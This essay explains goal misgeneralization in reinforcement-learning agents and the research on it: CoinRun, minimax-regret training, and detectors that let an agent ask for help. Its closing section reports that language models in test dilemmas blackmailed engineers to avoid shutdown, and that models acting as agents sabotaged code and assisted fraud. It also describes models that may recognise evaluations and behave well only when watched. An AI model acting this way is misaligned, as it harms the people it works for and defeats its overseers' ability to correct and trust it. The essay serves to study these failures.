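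The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this experiment to explain how a model can draw the wrong general lesson from its training data and so acquire goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. Its description of the agent as going to the coin's original location is close enough for most readers, but the agent's run through the wall suggests that it had learned to move in a direction rather than to reach a particular place.

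A little variety in training doesn't always prevent goal misgeneralization. In a maze game, an agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, and the agents still relied on location until that region was quite large.

### Two definitions

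Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of what a system does in new conditions. One is that it is an "agent" pursuing some reward. The other is that it is a "device", a fixed routine with no aim. For a sequence of moves τ,

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) × prior(R), summed over possible rewards R
p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) × prior(d), summed over possible routines d

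A system misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new conditions is low and p_agent is, on average, larger than p_device. Langosco and colleagues calculated both for a small grid, where the possible goals were simply the squares. A lower number in the middle columns means a better explanation:

| Behaviour in new conditions | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
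| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | over 99.9% |
| Gets stuck | 72 | 69 | 7% |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | over 99.9% |

The first two behaviours both miss the goal, so a test that recorded only success would record the same failure for both, as with the two agents that each got 10 coins. Langosco and colleagues caused a loss of capability in CoinRun by changing the contrast of what the agent sees.

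The calculation is practical only for toy problems, because a realistic environment has too many possible goals and routines to sum over. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge this and add that choosing a useful prior over goals is generally hard.

Shah and colleagues give a looser definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. They call a system capable of a task if people could quickly tune it to do the task well. Goal misgeneralization then requires three things in the new conditions:

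- The system is capable of the intended task.
- Its behaviour doesn't accomplish that task.
- Its behaviour does accomplish some other task well.

The definition doesn't require the system to want anything or to represent a goal internally. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional and don't say how much tuning counts as quick.

The capability condition matters in practice. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains an agent on a grid where the goal and some lava never move. The agent's policy is a readable decision tree, so a person can see before testing that it hasn't learned to look for the goal, which is an advantage over a neural network. When the goal or the lava moves, the agent gets stuck. Unless it gets stuck at the goal's old position, this looks more like lost capability than skilful pursuit of another goal.

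The examples from Shah and colleagues are more varied than CoinRun:

- An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It collected penalties all the way, although it could observe its own past rewards, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random.
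- Another agent trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always about and shields were useful. In episodes of 200 steps it went on collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of the apples that earned it points. Agents that had trained for 100 steps at a time did not.
- Gopher, a language model that is now long obsolete, saw ten examples of algebra problems with two unknown values each, which it had to ask about. Given 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6.

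The first of these examples is the best evidence that an agent with a wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one, since an agent that did nothing would have avoided the penalties. It is also one of the few that nobody designed deliberately. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to show the problem, so those examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

### Why the textbook correction stalls

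To put CoinRun in the standard terms, let the input x be what the agent sees and the output y be the best next move. Moving the coin changes how common each kind of level is, so p(x) changes. But the reward was always for the coin, so the best move in any given situation is the same as before, and p(y|x) hasn't changed. (This assumes that the agent can see the whole level. If the coin is out of view, running right was always best in training but may now be wrong.)

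If the coin was at the wall in every training level, the training data has no levels with the coin elsewhere, so importance weighting can't help.

Suppose instead that 2% of 100,000 training levels have a moved coin and that every level in use does. Each of those 2,000 levels gets a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, and the rest get zero. The effective sample size is

(2,000 × 50)² / (2,000 × 50²) = 2,000

or 2% of the data. The agent would have to learn to jump gaps and dodge enemies from those levels alone.

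Yet Langosco and colleagues got good results from 2% without any weights. The other 98,000 levels still teach the agent how to play, and going for the coin is the right policy in those levels too, so one policy works for both kinds of level. This fits Storkey's argument in the 2009 book that a model flexible enough to be right everywhere needs no correction for covariate shift.

### Training against the worst levels

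In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize goal misgeneralization as a kind of shift. They are concerned that advanced systems could use their growing capabilities to pursue the wrong goal. They start with a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, and a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner.

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner.
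- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible score on the true goal.
- A proxy-distinguishing shift is one in which the share of C-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in use, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

Training never finds exactly the best policy, so they assume it can stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best. Their first theorem is that if α is no larger than ε, one of those policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly and loses more than βC in use. Such a policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 point on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and C = 0.8, the loss is at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.8 in use.

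Their remedy is to train for the lowest worst-case regret:

min over policies π, max over level distributions Λ: (best possible score on Λ) − (score of π on Λ)

This is distributionally robust optimization with regret in place of risk. The change matters because an adversary that minimizes the agent's score could choose mazes where no mouse can reach the cheese, which teach the agent nothing. Regret on those mazes is zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret avoids them.

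By the second theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also scores within ε of the best possible at deployment, whatever mix of levels occurs there. An ideal policy that can see which level it is in has no regret on any level, so this minimum is zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels.

The guarantee requires that the developer can generate distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. If the developer can't generate such levels, there may be nothing to find. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers training situations in which exactly the same behaviour is best for two different goals. If the training method could return any capable agent that does well in those situations, it could return one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere, though the result doesn't show that this is likely.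 This is Goodman's riddle about green and "grue", with goals in place of colours.

In practice nobody can search every mix of levels, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that approximate the idea. A second program stores levels where the agent's estimated regret is high, and the agent trains on those. One version only reuses levels it has already drawn at random, while a more flexible one also edits them.

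They compared these methods with ordinary training on random levels in three maze games. Ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels in two of the games and 1% in the third, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun isn't a general rule. In one of the games where ordinary training needed 10%, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. The editing method, when given exact regret, performed well in all three games at every nonzero share they tested, down to 0.001%.

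The method's main weakness is that a developer usually has to estimate regret. One estimate takes the agent's best score so far on a level and subtracts its current average. Suppose the best possible score is 0.9, the agent's best so far is 0.2 and its average is 0.1. The true regret is 0.8, but the estimate is 0.1, so the program passes over a level the agent badly needs to train on. In the most complex game, where high scores on distinguishing levels rarely happen by chance, the editing method with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

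### Can a detector notice the moved coin?

A developer who can't anticipate the shift might still detect it. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues that shift contributes to harms ranging from medical errors to rogue AI, and that an agent in an unfamiliar situation should ask for help. In 2024, Tu Trinh, Plaut and two co-authors tested this approach on CoinRun with the coin moved. They used 1,000 random seeds, five measures of the agent's uncertainty, and Deep SVDD, which flags inputs whose features lie far from a learned centre.

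Asking for help improved the results whichever method was used to decide when to ask. But asking at random times worked better than all five uncertainty measures and about as well as Deep SVDD. Methods that used the agent's internal state tended to trigger a request only after the agent had made a mistake.

The likely reason is that the agent's internal features didn't seem to represent the coin. If moving the coin doesn't change the features, it can't change any score calculated from them. The classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had the same problem, since its features for dogs were almost the same as its features for cats.

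A 2026 follow-up by Pavel Czempin and co-authors, which Plaut summarises, found slightly more encouraging results. When the agent asks for help, an expert takes over for the rest of the level. Asking when the agent's most likely move had a low probability worked better than choosing levels at random, but Deep SVDD and an ensemble did no better than random.

The other successful method asks for help with a small fixed probability at every step. It works because an agent that misses the coin stays in the level longer. With a 1% chance per step, an agent that finishes in 50 steps has a 39% chance of asking at least once, while one still in the level after 200 steps has an 87% chance of having asked. Plaut points out that the method depends on the wrong goal being harmless in CoinRun. If touching the wall were fatal, most requests would come too late.

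The follow-up also had little room for improvement. Its average scores range from about 8.2 to 9.6, and a coin is worth 10, so even an agent without help seems to have run into the coin on most levels.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, testing 23 methods in 19 environments. Asking for help at random again did surprisingly well, and no method was best in more than three environments. Scores based on the agent's output beat Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19.

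To see what a good method would need, Danesh and colleagues also trained programs directly on the test conditions to decide when to ask for help. In 15 environments, these programs did better when given the raw observations than when given only the agent's features or outputs. An agent trained only to work alone may not learn much about when it needs help. However, the CoinRun levels in this study were harder than the training levels and didn't have a moved coin, so they tested lost capability, not a wrong goal.

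A developer who recorded the coin's position could detect the shift from a single level with the coin in the middle. The difficulty is knowing to record it, when thousands of other things also vary from level to level.

### A new name for an old problem?

Goal misgeneralization is closely related to two concepts in mainstream machine learning, shortcut learning and underspecification. Shortcut learning is the reliance on misleading cues, which Robert Geirhos and co-authors describe in the 2020 paper that Hashimoto assigns. Underspecification, from a 2020 paper by Alexander D'Amour and co-authors, means that training doesn't determine which of many equally good models a developer gets. Langosco and colleagues accept that CoinRun is underspecified, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization as similar to shortcut learning, but with a shortcut in the reward instead of the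 behaviour. Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralization a strict subset of the ways models fail to generalize.

Plaut doubts that talk of goals is the best starting point, because a system's "true internal goal" isn't observable and may not be a coherent idea, whereas anyone can test whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. On this view, a wrong goal matters because it predicts bad behaviour later. Plaut still distinguishes a system that tries to be safe and fails from one that doesn't try.

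Some evidence supports this caution. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of goals, and that their choice between them was often inexplicable. In CoinRun, the actor and the critic learned different things, so it isn't obvious which contains the agent's goal.

On the other side, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* found surprisingly orderly preferences. It trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs. Nothing in training had rewarded a choice between objects. The study gave each object a score and modelled the choices as

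P(agent picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score_A − score_B)))

If A scores 1 more than B, and B scores 1 more than C, the agent should pick A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice for 90% of the remaining pairs. The scores couldn't predict its choices this well if the agent had no stable preferences.

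The agent also kept its preference for features of an early goal after training on a different one, even if the new goal didn't share them. A developer who looked only at the last stage of training would therefore misjudge how the agent would behave in a new environment.

Stable preferences are still hard to predict. These agents mostly followed shape rather than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it followed colour, choosing the gem 89% of the time.

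CoinRun is a case of covariate shift, but knowing that wouldn't have helped anyone predict that the agent would run through the end wall. The guess that its goal was "go right" did predict this, and it also implies that more practice with obstacles wouldn't fix the problem. Goals therefore deserve separate treatment when a system acts skilfully over many steps, but the idea adds nothing for a classifier that recognises a hospital instead of a disease.

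### Does safety training carry over in language models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from small agents in games. Plaut knows of no systematic study in language models and no demonstration outside video games, though there is one in the language model Gopher. Language models are hard to study partly because their training data are vast and usually secret, so researchers can't easily tell whether a test situation is new to the model.

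The closest work studies whether training a model to behave well in some situations changes its behavior in others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier tests in which models from several companies, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes did things like blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers tried several kinds of training on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude.

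Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people well on their own ethical dilemmas worked better. It cut the model's misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although advising someone is quite different from acting alone. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about AI systems behaving well, cut misbehaviour by more than two-thirds. Kutasov and colleagues also found that a wider range of training situations helped, much as moving the coin did.

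In the first of these results, the training examples and the test shared features that had nothing to do with good behaviour, and the model may have learned those features, just as some OOD detectors learn to recognise one dataset. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe four further kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A good score on the blackmail test therefore doesn't show that a model behaves well in general.

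A bad score also doesn't show how often a model would misbehave in real use. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have results visceral enough to make the risk real to policymakers. That is a reasonable aim, but researchers can't estimate how often misbehavior occurs from scenarios they chose for their impact.

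The success reported in *Teaching Claude Why* may not be typical either. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Testing becomes harder still if a model can tell a test from real use. Plaut treats the move from supervised to unsupervised conditions as a critical distribution shift, because a model could behave well only while people are watching. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs than before that the model knew when it was being evaluated. This evidence doesn't show that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is checking.

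But if a model can always tell when it is being tested, "being tested" is like the coin next to the wall. It is true of every test and false of every real case, so tests and real cases don't overlap, and developers can't predict what the model will do in use by reweighting the test results. More realistic tests help only if the model can't tell them from real use. If it can, developers have to monitor the model in real use, where a mistake can already do harm.
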